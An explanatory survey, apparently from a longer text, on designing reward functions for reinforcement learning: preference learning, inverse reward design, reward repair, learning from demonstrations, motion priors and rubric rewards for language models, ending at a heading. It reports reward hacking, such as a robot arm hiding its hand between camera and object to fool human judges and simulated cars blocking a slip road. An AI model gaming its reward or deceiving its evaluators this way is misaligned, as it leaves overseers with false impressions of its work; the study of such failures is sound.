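In the first experiment, the goal was to drive fast. The researchers produced 1,429 comparisons from 56 laps by the game's built-in drivers, always preferring the faster lap. They learned only the weight on progress along the track and kept all the other weights fixed.

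| Source of the progress weight | Weight | Lap time | Incomplete laps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reward | 1.0 | 276.0 s | 5.0 |
| Bradley–Terry loss | 0.5 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
| Soft-TAC | 7.0 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |

Some comparisons contradicted the reward whatever the weight. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, they cancelled out the others and held the weight at 0.5.

In a second experiment, Soft-TAC learned the weights on overtaking and collisions from 118 comparisons. For an aggressive style, it raised the overtaking weight from 0.5 to 2.7 and cut the collision penalty almost to zero. For a timid style, it set the overtaking weight to zero and raised the collision penalty from 0.5 to 2.4. The aggressive agents hit other cars and left the track more often than agents with the default reward, but they didn't finish in significantly better positions.

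These experiments tuned the reward by adjusting one or two weights on existing terms. The labels came from lap times and measures such as collisions, not from people watching the races. A designer who can measure lap time could have tried several progress weights and kept the fastest agent. The experiments also show that the choice of loss matters, since the standard loss produced a worse weight than the default.

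Soft-TAC's tolerance of contradictions also has a drawback, because the comparisons it ignores may be evidence that the reward is missing a term. A designer should look at them before dismissing them as noise.

### A language model as the judge

Jian, Wei and colleagues, in *LAPP*, used a language model instead of people to train a simulated four-legged robot to do a backflip. GPT-4o mini received a description of the desired behaviour and numerical records of two attempts, such as the robot's height, tilt and foot contacts, and chose the better one. A network learned to predict these choices from the last eight steps of movement. The robot then trained on

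reward = hand-written reward + β × predicted preference

with β = 50 for the backflip and 1 for every other task.

| Training method | Average maximum rotation |
|---|---|
| Hand-written reward alone | 49.0° |
| Reward code from Eureka | 52.8° |
| LAPP, with a simpler network that sees only the current step | 57.2° |
| LAPP, with labels from the whole of training | 39.6° |
| LAPP | 360° |

Only the full version completed the flip. It retrained its network on recent attempts, and its judge could change standards as the robot improved, which a fixed reward doesn't allow. For walking, for example, the judge could prefer standing to lying down at first and attend to the gait later.

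The researchers helped all five versions get started by first teaching the robot to jump, then starting some episodes in mid-air and making the robot lighter during training. They acknowledge that an earlier project got a four-legged robot to do a backflip with hand-written rewards by dividing the movement into five stages, each with its own reward. Preference learning therefore saved expert work on this task, but it wasn't the only way to solve it.

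The method also controlled how the robot walked. It took 4.54 steps per second with instructions for quick steps, 1.67 with instructions for slow ones, and 2.78 with the hand-written reward alone. The researchers transferred walking and stair-climbing policies to a physical robot, but tested the backflip only in simulation.

### The cost of labels

People's time was affordable in the original experiments. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for the same Atari run cost $25. But difficult tasks can require many more comparisons. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that needed more than 10,000 to teach a robot to press a button.

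Instead of paying people for their judgements, LAPP uses a language model's guesses at their preferences, and a full training run cost $2.50 to $3 in language-model fees. The researchers also had to decide which measurements the language model would see.

Yu and colleagues still rely on human judgements but ask for fewer of them. Their search works like Eureka's, with six rewards per round, except that a person replaces the task metric. The person watches videos of the six trained agents and picks the best and the worst, and the language model uses those choices to write six more rewards. Finding the best of six takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the rest takes four. Five rounds therefore take 45 comparisons, and choosing the overall winner takes four more, for a total of 49.

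With these 49 comparisons, the method matched or beat three older preference-learning methods on all nine simulated tasks, even when those methods had 15,000. The preferences came from a formula, and each score was the best result from several searches. Yu and colleagues report that their method also did better on average scores.

Most of the saving seems to come from the language model's existing knowledge of such tasks. When the researchers had it write 30 rewards with no feedback, the best of these beat every result from the older methods on six of the seven harder tasks and nearly matched them on the seventh. Preferences from five volunteers improved on the 30 unaided rewards by about 18% on average, but by only about 1% on two of the five tasks.

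The comparisons also require more computing. Christiano and colleagues cut many clips from a single training run, whereas each of the 30 videos here needs its own trained agent. The whole search took less than a day on one powerful graphics processor, but if each agent took ten days to train, the 30 runs would add up to 300 days of training.

### A draft reward as evidence

A designer who writes a reward usually has certain situations in mind. The weights that matter in those situations deserve some trust, but others may be arbitrary. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot whose designer expects dirt paths and grass. She writes a reward that favours dirt and never thinks about lava. If the robot encounters lava and follows her reward literally, it may go straight through.

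Their method treats the draft as an observation and infers which true rewards would make it a sensible choice. It assumes that designers tend to pick drafts that work well in the environments they tested:

P(draft | true reward, environment) ∝ e^(βV)

V is the true return of the behaviour that the draft produces in that environment, and β reflects how reliably the designer picks good drafts. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward.

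Suppose the designer's test map lets the robot cross two cells of grass in six moves or go around in eight. Each move costs 1, and the draft sends the robot around. There are two hypotheses about the true reward:

- Grass costs 3 per cell. Going around then costs 8 and going across costs 12. With β = 1, a designer choosing between a draft that leads around and one that leads across picks the first 98% of the time.
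- Grass costs nothing. Going around still costs 8 and going across costs 6, so the designer picks the first draft only 12% of the time.

If both hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, the draft raises the probability of the first to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12), or 89%. But the test map contains no lava, so the draft's behaviour has the same true return whatever lava's true weight is. The draft therefore provides no information about that weight, even if it gives lava a weight of zero.

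Now the robot faces a new map. It earns 10 for arriving, and it can cross two cells of lava in six moves or go around in ten. Suppose a cell of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10.

| Value of each lava cell | Return across | Return around |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −16 | 0 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 24 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 0 |
| Worst case | −16 | 0 |

A robot that maximises its average return across the possible rewards crosses the lava, just as it would if it took the draft reward literally. Its plan is the same as for the average of those rewards, so its uncertainty doesn't change what it does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst case, and it goes around the lava.

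In the simplest tests, this reliably kept the robot off lava. In a harder version, the robot had 50 noisy measurements of each cell and no indicator for lava. It still avoided lava when the draft reward was a linear function of the measurements. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. Those labels weren't a linear function of the measurements, so the inference had to both find a linear reward that matched the draft's behaviour and work out how uncertain that reward was.

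Worst-case planning also depends on where the designer sets zero. Suppose the designer measures lava as the number of lava cells minus two. Going across now scores 4 in every case, while going around scores 20, 0 or −20, so the robot crosses even though the map hasn't changed. The researchers tried several reference points and got the best results by comparing each route with the average behaviour in the training environment, which has no lava.

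The drawback of this caution is that the robot would avoid the unfamiliar cells even if they contained gold. The method also needs at least one candidate reward that reasonably approximates the true one. If the designer describes terrain by the red, green and blue values of its colour, a weighted sum of those values probably can't represent what the designer wants, and more inference won't fix that.

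Asking the designer what they want is often better than guessing. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a method that chooses the environment where the designer's next revision should most reduce uncertainty about the intended reward. The designer checks how the draft reward behaves there, revises it and receives another environment. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour in new environments more quickly, and the current reward tended to fail in the environments the method chose. The designer can also add terms when revising the reward, so an environment that exposes a problem can lead to restructuring.

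### One draft per environment

A designer who tunes one reward for several environments may fix the behaviour in one and make it worse in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment, then inferred a single reward from them.

The system takes the behaviour each draft produces in the environment it was written for and finds the rewards that score all those behaviours highly. The robot then plans with the average of these rewards. Averaging the drafts' weights directly wouldn't work, because a draft for a room without a vase could have any weight on vases.

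In one study, 30 people recruited online used sliders to set the weights for routes across grids with different types of terrain. In another, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm that moved near a person, a vase and a table. Each participant tried both methods, and the researchers measured regret, the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour. Averaged over the two studies, designing for one environment at a time took 51% less time and led to 70% less regret in new environments. Participants also rated it much easier.

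Part of the benefit might have come from the inference rather than from splitting up the work. To check, Ratner and colleagues applied similar inference to the rewards that people had designed for all environments at once. This helped on the grids, but designing a reward separately for each environment still led to less regret in both studies.

In further experiments on grids, separate drafts did best when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types, and about as well as a joint design when each map contained two or all five. With two types, the trade-offs were easy under either method, and with five, every draft had to balance all the types. Separate drafts clearly saved time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, although they led to lower regret for every number of maps.

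The participants had an easier job than most designers because they could see the target route. The right weights also existed, because the researchers had generated that route using a weighted sum of the same terms. The studies therefore show a better way to tune, but separate drafts alone would not have revealed a missing term.

### Repairing a faulty draft

Inverse reward design relies on the draft working where the designer tested it. More than half of the Hungry Thirsty experts submitted a reward that failed in at least one layout they were meant to handle. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from drafts that produce bad behaviour and add a learned correction:

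repaired reward = draft + g

Here g is a neural network that assigns a correction to each move from one state to another. In each round, the system trains an agent on the current reward and collects preferences between the agent's runs and those of a reference policy, such as one that copies a few human examples. It then updates g and trains again.

A small correction may be enough, as with the delivery robot that gets a bonus for approaching the goal. Going straight to the goal returned 16, while stepping back and forth for a whole episode returned 50. Subtracting 1 for every step away from the goal reduces the second return to 0 and leaves the first at 16, so the rest of the reward function can stay as it is.

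A preference for the straight route doesn't determine this correction, because raising that route's return to 51 would also fit. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two penalties to the Bradley–Terry loss to steer the network towards lowering the reward of bad behaviour. One discourages corrections to runs that the draft already ranked correctly. When the draft ranked a pair wrongly, the other discourages corrections to the preferred run. Without these penalties, the network tended to reward the reference policy's mistakes, because people had preferred that policy's runs overall. Both penalties fade over time in case the draft has faults other than giving bad behaviour too much reward.

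The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks whose draft rewards had known faults. In one, the draft rewarded the average speed of traffic, and self-driving cars learned to block a slip road so nobody could join the motorway. The others involved lockdown rules, insulin doses and watering tomatoes. With the same number of preferences, the repaired rewards did at least as well as rewards learned from scratch in every task, and usually improved faster. The agents also outperformed the reference policies.

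These preferences came from a formula with some random error. The formula compared complete runs, which a person might struggle to do, since a single run in the insulin task lasts 5,760 steps. The results support keeping a draft that is mostly right, but they don't show how many human answers it would take to repair it.

### Optimising a learned reward too hard

A learned reward is reliable only for behaviour similar to the examples it was trained on, and optimising against it favours whatever scores highest. Suppose the reward greatly overrates one behaviour in a thousand. A search that tries ten behaviours has about a 1% chance of finding one of these, while a search that tries 10,000 is almost certain to. The reward could pass a test on 100 randomly chosen behaviours and still fail under strong optimisation.

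When Christiano and colleagues collected all their human comparisons at the start of training, the reward learned for Pong, a simple table-tennis game, captured the value of not losing points but not of scoring them. The agent sometimes learned to keep the ball in play forever, repeating the same sequence of shots. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent learns, so that the comparisons cover its new behaviour.

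Adding more preferences can make the results worse. This happened to some of the other methods in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' tests, because a small change in the reward could cause a large change in the policy. A designer without a task metric might not notice which update caused the decline.

They also trained agents on the repaired rewards for longer than during the repair. Performance held up or improved in the traffic and lockdown tasks but eventually fell in the insulin task. The drop is another reason to repeat the comparisons during a long final run, and to stop the run when people no longer prefer the newer behaviour.

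### What the judge cannot see

More comparisons don't help if the clips don't show the fault. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the people judging it. The judges could all have answered carefully and still taught the robot the wrong behavior. A second camera or a contact sensor would have helped more than collecting more judgements from the same angle.

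Sometimes people can see everything an agent does but can't interpret it. In the Atari game Q*bert, agents trained on human feedback failed to get past the first level, perhaps because the short clips were confusing. Yu and colleagues left a robot dog out of their human trials because volunteers couldn't tell from video whether it was following its commands. This is easy to check with a formula that compares the commanded speed with the actual speed.

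Human comparisons can also miss rare events. If one clip in 10,000 shows a collision, 900 comparisons have only about a 16% chance of including one. For a fault that a sensor can detect, a hand-written penalty or a constraint is safer than relying on the fault to appear in the clips.

### Keeping the reward readable

Hand-written reward terms are easier to check than a learned reward. Simple arithmetic showed that one Hungry Thirsty reward encouraged the agent to stay at the water. A designer can't check a network with thousands of parameters that way, and has to score many examples with it and look for unexpected scores.

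Learned rewards can stay readable if the designer limits their form. In Gran Turismo, Muslimani and colleagues could explain the agents' aggression by a collision weight near zero. Anyone who wanted a fast but clean driver could have seen the problem before training. Yu and colleagues' method produces code that a designer can read and edit. The draft in a repaired reward also stays readable, and the designer can list the moves with the largest corrections.

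Designers can also write the terms they know how to measure and learn only the rest, as Jian and colleagues did for the backflip. They then need to weight the two parts relative to each other. A weight of 1 worked for the other tasks, but Jian and colleagues raised it to 50 for the backflip because some terms in the hand-written reward were so large.

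## When should the objective come from demonstrations?

Someone who can recognise good driving can often drive well too, and two minutes of driving contain far more information than a choice between two clips. A person can also do a task without being able to write a reward for it. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) say they can drive competently but couldn't confidently write a reward for driving well, which would have to balance following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb, lane changes and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane.

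Designers use demonstrations in three ways. Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from the demonstrations. A motion prior rewards the agent for moving like a recorded person or animal, while a separate reward covers the task.

### Copying actions

Copying demonstrations suits tasks in which the current situation determines the right action, such as following a marked path. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell's *Learning to Search* describes an early success, ALVINN, a vehicle whose neural network predicted the steering angle from an image of the road.

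Longer journeys are harder because the right turn now may depend on a ditch 200 metres ahead. A program that only copies doesn't plan, so the designer has to supply measurements that already capture such consequences. Errors also add up over a long route. If a program makes each decision correctly 99% of the time and one mistake spoils the route, it gets through 200 decisions only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰).

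Abbeel and Ng compared inverse reinforcement learning with copying an expert's actions on grids of 128 × 128 cells, where 30% of moves failed. Inverse reinforcement learning came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A program that repeated the expert's actions in familiar cells and moved at random elsewhere needed far more demonstrations. That is a crude way to copy, but programs that instead applied one rule to each block of 16 × 16 cells never reached the expert's performance.

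### Matching the expert's totals

Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert is pursuing a weighted sum of known terms with unknown weights. An agent that matches the expert's average total for every term earns the same return under any weights, so it does as well as the expert even if nobody ever learns them. Their algorithm, often called feature matching, has four steps:

1. Pick any policy and record its average total for each term.
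2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. (The squares of the weights may add up to at most 1, since otherwise doubling them would double the margin.)
3. Stop if the margin is close to zero.
4. Otherwise, train a new policy on those weights, record its totals and go back to step 2.

Suppose the delivery robot's terms are deliveries and units of battery charge left at the end of the day. The expert makes 3 deliveries and finishes with 4 units. The starting policy wanders until the battery is flat, so it scores zero on both.

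| Round | Weights (deliveries, charge) | Expert's margin | New policy (deliveries, charge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6, 0.8 | 5 | 1, 7 |
| 2 | 0.99, −0.14 | 2.4 | 5, 1 |
| 3 | None favour the expert | 0 | – |

In round 1, the expert scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 and the wandering robot scores 0. Training on those weights produces a cautious robot that scores 6.2. In round 2, the new weights must also score the expert above the cautious robot, and training on them produces a robot that rushes. The algorithm then stops. A robot that is cautious on half its days and rushes on the other half averages 3 deliveries and 4 units, the same as the expert.

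No single day looks like the expert's, though. The weights also differ from the expert's, since those in round 2 penalise saving charge. Abbeel and Ng stress that their algorithm may never recover the true reward. It guarantees only that the mixture does about as well as the expert, and that at least one of the policies does so on its own. They suggest having the designer look through the policies and choose one.

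Their theorem also guarantees that about 19,000 demonstrations are enough for 15 terms, a 95% chance of success and an error of a tenth of the largest possible return. In practice, they needed far fewer. In a driving simulator with 15 terms, one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm produced a recognisable imitation of each. In the polite style, both the demonstrator and the trained car spent 60% of their time in the right-hand lane. When the goal was to hit other cars, the demonstrator was in collision 12% of the time and the trained car 13%.

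### When the list of terms is incomplete

Feature matching still fails if a needed term is missing. The delivery robot's original terms couldn't distinguish the route past people at work from the one that avoids them, so the algorithm can stop with a robot that goes past them even if the expert never does. Abbeel and Ng prove that the loss is at most proportional to the largest reward that the terms fail to capture, which is reassuring when the omission is slight but not when it affects someone's safety.

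Ratliff and colleagues let the objective take a more flexible form. Their method, LEARCH, works with a route planner that looks for the path with the lowest total cost, where a cost is simply a negative reward:

1. Plan a route using the current costs.
2. Compare it with the expert's route between the same two points.
3. Mark the terrain on the planned route for a higher cost and the terrain on the expert's route for a lower one. Where the two routes cross the same kind of terrain, the changes cancel.
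4. Fit a simple function to these corrections, so that they carry over to similar terrain, and repeat.

Before planning, LEARCH slightly lowers the penalty on terrain away from the expert's route, so the expert's route must have a lower total penalty than the alternatives by a margin. This also rules out a useless solution in which every penalty is zero and all routes tie.

The function in step 4 can be a decision tree or a neural network, so the result doesn't have to be a weighted sum of the original measurements. For example, it could penalize vegetation lightly on level ground and heavily on a slope. LEARCH can also build a new term from raw data, as it did from greyscale satellite images, but it can't recover something no sensor recorded.

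### Crusher

Crusher was an off-road vehicle that could cross ditches, boulders and dense vegetation. Its planner needed a cost for every patch of ground so that it could decide, for example, how much vegetation to drive through to avoid a small ditch. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) compared costs that engineers had set by hand with costs that LEARCH learned from demonstrations.

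One of their tests separates the benefit of better weights from the benefit of better terms. On a site of 2 square kilometres, they measured how far the planned routes departed from an expert's routes, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Source of the costs | Departure from expert routes |
|---|---|
| Five terrain classes, costs set by hand | 0.56 |
| The same classes, costs learned | 0.52 |
| Full image measurements, costs learned | 0.43 |

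Learning better costs for the same five terrain classes reduced the error by 0.04. Replacing the classes with richer measurements reduced it by another 0.09, so most of the improvement came from restructuring. Using demonstrations also saved time, since drawing example routes took 12 minutes, while labelling terrain for the classes took 40 and tuning their costs took another 20.

The larger saving was in the costs for Crusher's own cameras and laser sensors. Over more than three years, engineers changed the structure of the hand-written formula 145 times and its parameters more than 300 times, which Silver and colleagues estimate took hundreds of hours. The demonstrations took a few hours and covered about 3 km. The team stored the raw sensor data, so when the perception software changed, it could relearn the costs by reprocessing the old drives instead of recording new ones.

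The hours aren't a perfectly fair comparison, because the learned costs used measurements that the team had developed during those same years. But the field results were close. Each version drove 295 stretches between waypoints, and a safety operator stopped the vehicle when necessary:

| Costs on board | Average speed | Safety stops (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-engineered | 3.24 m/s | 8 |
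| Learned for the long-range planner | 3.34 m/s | 16 |
| Learned for the short-range planner | 3.28 m/s | 10 |
| The same, with demonstrations adapted to that planner | 3.39 m/s | 9 |

The version with 16 stops shows that a learned objective can work with one algorithm and fail with another, as the Hungry Thirsty rewards did. The long-range planner doesn't account for how sharply Crusher can turn, so it goes around an obstacle even when costs are fairly low. The short-range planner, which actually steers, needs higher costs before it will swerve. The last version replaced each stretch of human driving with the closest manoeuvre that the short-range planner could perform. It drove faster than the hand-engineered version, backed up less and drew less motor current. The difference between 8 and 9 stops isn't statistically significant, but with so few stops, a moderate difference in safety could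 go undetected.

The team later extended the method from terrain to preferences about how a vehicle moves. *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2012) reports that in head-to-head tests, in simulation and on a real vehicle, demonstrations produced better driving than hand tuning and took less of the experts' time. As with Crusher, the people who ran the comparison had developed the method. *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation* (Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues, 2008) likewise describes using a few demonstrations to set the trade-offs between cost terms for a robotic car in a parking lot. If the designer has already chosen the cost terms, learning from demonstrations is a quicker way of tuning and doesn't change the form of the objective.

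### The Stanford helicopter

Feature matching was less successful on a real helicopter. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, Abbeel, Coates and colleagues set out to make a 13-pound model helicopter flip, roll and fly steeply tilted circles called funnels. Their reward had 24 terms, including errors in position and speed, the size of the control inputs and how quickly those inputs changed. They recorded a pilot and ran the algorithm, but many of the weights it produced along the way were unsafe to fly. With the delivery robot, the algorithm reached the expert's averages by way of one policy that was too cautious and another that rushed. Similar extremes could crash a helicopter, which may be why so many of the weights were unsafe.

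The team kept the demonstrations and set the weights by hand. After each attempt, they compared the controller's flight with the pilot's and adjusted the weights on the terms that differed most. After about an hour of this for the flip, the controller could flip indefinitely in simulation. The real helicopter oscillated, which it hadn't done when the pilot flipped it, so the team raised the penalty for changing the controls. The comparison with the pilot showed them which weight to change, while a score for the whole flight would have shown only that something was wrong.

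Penalising every change in the controls worked for funnels, but a flip requires some quick changes. A new weight could not fix this fault, because the term would still penalise necessary and unwanted changes alike. The team therefore calculated an ideal sequence of control inputs in advance and penalised only departures from it. The finished controller flew twelve funnel circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots can keep this up for only one or two circuits.

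In later work, the demonstrations also supplied the path to follow. Abbeel, Coates and Ng explain in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* that such a path is hard to write by hand because it has to trace the manoeuvre and also be one that the helicopter can physically fly. Their pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and they kept roughly the best five attempts. Every attempt had mistakes, but the mistakes differed, so an algorithm could estimate the path that the pilot had intended. The algorithm had to line up the recordings in time, because the pilot flew them at different speeds, and account for the physics, because a plain average of several flights may be impossible to fly.

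The reward then penalised departures from the estimated path, and a fairly wide range of rewards worked. The team thinks this is because the helicopter could follow the estimated path almost exactly, whereas it often couldn't follow paths written by hand. When a path is impossible to follow, the weights determine which errors are kept small at the expense of others, but they matter much less when all the errors can be small at once. The team could teach a new manoeuvre in under an hour, and the controllers flew at least as well as the pilot.

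### Learning style from a dog

A recording of an animal shows what natural movement looks like, although it contains no motor commands for a robot to copy. Peng, Ma and colleagues introduced adversarial motion priors in *AMP* to make animated characters move naturally while they carry out simple tasks. Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) then used the method on a physical four-legged robot in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*.

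The task reward had only two terms, one for following the commanded speed and one for following the commanded turn. The style reward came from 4.5 seconds of motion capture of a German Shepherd, which the researchers adapted to the robot's body. A neural network called a discriminator looks at two successive states of the body and learns to output 1 if they come from the dog and −1 if they come from the robot. If D is its output, the style reward is

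max(0, 1 − 0.25(D − 1)²)

A movement earns a reward of 1 if the discriminator's output D is 1, 0.75 if D is 0, and 0 if D is −1. The discriminator and the policy train together, so the robot has to move more and more like the dog to keep its reward. Feature matching also alternates between telling the expert from the learner and training the learner to reduce the difference. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* draws this parallel when it describes the inferred reward as a classifier.

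The researchers compared three rewards in simulation. With the task reward alone, the robot moved by vibrating its legs so violently that the researchers didn't try the policy on hardware. The second reward added 13 style terms that another team had written by hand, mostly penalties for unwanted movements. The third replaced all 13 with the motion prior. With this reward, the robot followed its speed commands and used less energy per unit of weight and distance than with either of the others. It also changed gait with speed, pacing at 0.8 metres per second and trotting at 1.7, although nobody had written a rule for when to switch.

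The result fits the case for restructuring because each of the 13 terms described a fault that someone had noticed, while the recording covered many aspects of movement that nobody had listed. However, the comparison involved only one robot and one hand-written reward.

### Motion priors on humanoids

Several humanoid projects have since turned to motion priors for the same reason. Menlo's *Tutorial 7* describes a robot, Asimov, that followed speed commands and withstood pushes but walked with a slight limp. Improving the gait would have taken difficult reward tuning, so the team tried a motion prior. *Learning to Walk in Costume* (2025) uses one on a humanoid whose design prioritizes appearance.

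Hand-written terms are still in use, however. The task reward in *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) includes penalties for drifting sideways, rotating the body too fast and exceeding position limits.

Recorded motion also leaves out the forces that produced it. *ADP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained the discriminator on quantities such as momentum and contact forces, using calculated reference movements instead of recorded ones. Compared with a humanoid trained with an ordinary motion prior, the resulting humanoid withstood pushes 16.7% stronger at the same 80% success rate, recovered in about half the time and followed speed commands with 35.4% less error. A robot can look natural and still be easy to knock over, so a designer who cares about balance needs reference data that includes information about balance.

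The discriminator can also cause trouble during training. Early on, the robot moves so unlike the recording that the discriminator can easily tell them apart, a problem that *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) calls saturation. If D is −1 for everything the robot tries, every movement earns a style reward of zero, so the reward doesn't indicate which movement was closer to the recording. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) adds that the reward can change abruptly between similar movements and keeps shifting as the policy changes. Its method learns a smoother reward without a discriminator and produces motions of comparable quality.

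### The weight that remains

A motion prior replaces many style weights with one, which sets how much style counts relative to the task. Escontrela and colleagues weighted style at 0.65 and the task at 0.35. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), which learns style from 127 clips of people walking, weights style at 0.1 and the task at 0.9. Somebody had to choose the weights in both cases, though they aren't directly comparable because the task rewards differ.

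The weighting of task and style matters when the task requires movement that the recordings don't contain. Suppose a robot is told to run faster than anything in its recordings. An awkward run at full speed scores 1 for task and 0.5 for style, while a slower, natural run scores 0.6 for task and 1 for style. With weights of 0.35 on task and 0.65 on style, the slower run scores higher, 0.86 to 0.68. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the awkward run scores higher, 0.95 to 0.64. The two runs tie at a task weight of about 0.56. *DAMP* (2026) adjusts the balance during training, which requires choosing a rule for changing the weight instead of a fixed value.

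When the goal is to copy a single clip, a discriminator can also replace the weights between different kinds of error. The reward for tracking a clip is usually a weighted sum of scores for joint angles, positions and speeds. *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators* (Zhang, Bashkirov et al., 2025) instead gives the whole list of errors to a discriminator, whose only example of success is a list of zeros. As the character reduces some errors, the discriminator concentrates on the rest. It can also combine errors nonlinearly.

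Simulated characters trained this way performed acrobatics about as well as those trained with carefully tuned rewards. *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) adopts the method to avoid retuning weights for each movement of a simulated human body. But the method needs a target at which every error is zero. A designer who has to trade speed against energy use has no such target, since the two can't both be perfect at once.

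### Imperfect demonstrators

Even experts give demonstrations that no sensible reward explains. If a driver crosses a uniform field of grass by a slightly roundabout route, any positive cost for grass gives the direct route a lower total cost, so LEARCH keeps lowering the cost of grass without matching the driver. In one of Crusher's examples, this lowered the cost of grass so much that the planner stopped reproducing a different, perfectly good demonstration. Silver and colleagues corrected this by giving the increases and the decreases in cost equal total influence at each step.

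They also treated each demonstration as a corridor and let the planner choose the best path inside it. Two example routes had passed slightly too close to some trees, which kept the learned cost of trees low. Using the corridor tripled that cost. Too wide a corridor made the results worse because it smoothed away the driver's deliberate choices.

A driver may head into a dead end, see the wall and turn back. The recording then seems to show that the driver wanted the detour from the start. Silver and colleagues looked for moments that didn't fit the rest of the same drive even under a very flexible cost function. In one test, removing about 10% of the moments slightly improved predictions of other drives.

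*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* handles noisy demonstrations by assigning probabilities to the expert's choices. In the simplest case, where actions have predictable results, it bases the probabilities of routes on their returns, as the Bradley–Terry model does for clips. A route that returns 1 less than another is less likely but not impossible, so a small detour no longer contradicts the reward. Ratliff and colleagues credit this approach with removing another ambiguity, because many mixtures of policies can match an expert's totals and maximum entropy selects one.

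Demonstrations still don't reveal everything the expert wanted. Demonstrations on dry roads don't show how the expert would drive on ice, just as the draft reward didn't cover lava. The designer can ask for demonstrations on ice or write that part of the reward by hand.

### Tasks that nobody can demonstrate

The demonstrator doesn't have to be perfect, as the helicopter's funnels show, and the demonstration doesn't have to show the exact task. Abbeel, Coates and Ng used demonstrations of ordinary flips to teach their helicopter chaos, a manoeuvre that only exceptional pilots can fly. But somebody or something has to come close to performing the task. No person or animal can show a one-legged robot like Hopper how to do a backflip, although people can judge its attempts. If people can neither perform the task nor judge attempts at it, the designer has to find something to measure.

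## Does reweighting fix a rubric used to train a language model?

No program can check whether a reply to a worried patient is good, and people can't read every reply a language model writes during training. Many developers therefore use a rubric, a list of criteria for each question, and have another language model, the judge, mark which criteria an answer meets. They usually combine the marks into a weighted sum, often with 20 or 30 terms. When training on that sum makes the answers worse, they must choose, as a robot designer does, between changing the weights and changing the form of the reward function.

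### From verdicts to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared two kinds of aggregation, the step that turns the judge's verdicts into one number. In explicit aggregation, the judge gives each criterion a verdict c of 1 or 0, and the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Gunjal and colleagues set their rubric weights by hand: 1 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. They divided the weighted sum by the total weight to make rewards comparable between long and short rubrics. They also tested implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer a single score from 1 to 10, so nobody has to choose weights. This did better overall than the weighted sum, which they describe as easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune.

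The training algorithm is usually group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = (r − average r of the group) / standard deviation of r in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

### Buying back a missed criterion

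Suppose someone writes that they have had crushing chest pain for 20 minutes. The rubric gives 10 points for telling them to call an ambulance and 3 points for each of eight easier criteria, such as naming possible causes or suggesting questions to ask a doctor. The total is 34.

| Answer | Ambulance | Easier criteria met | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: two sentences, starting with the ambulance | Yes | 1 | 0.38 |
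| B: a long overview that never mentions an ambulance | No | 7 | 0.62 |
| C: a longer overview with the ambulance near the end | Yes | 8 | 1.00 |

B fails the critical criterion but still scores higher than A, because the seven easy criteria together carry more weight. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes the gains in such a sum as "mutually compensatory".

Reweighting can put A above B. If the ambulance is worth W points, A wins whenever W + 3 > 21, so W must be above 18. But no positive weights put A above C, because C meets every criterion that A meets and seven more. The rubric has no criterion for getting to the point, so there is no weight to raise for it.

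A larger weight also does nothing when every answer in the group misses the criterion. All the answers then lose the same W points, and subtracting the average cancels the deduction. A larger weight makes no difference when every answer meets the criterion either. In *RuACT* (2026), which trained the small model Qwen3-4B on medical questions, 61% of the criteria gave no signal, 25% because every answer missed them and 36% because every answer met them.

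### A model that scored higher and answered worse

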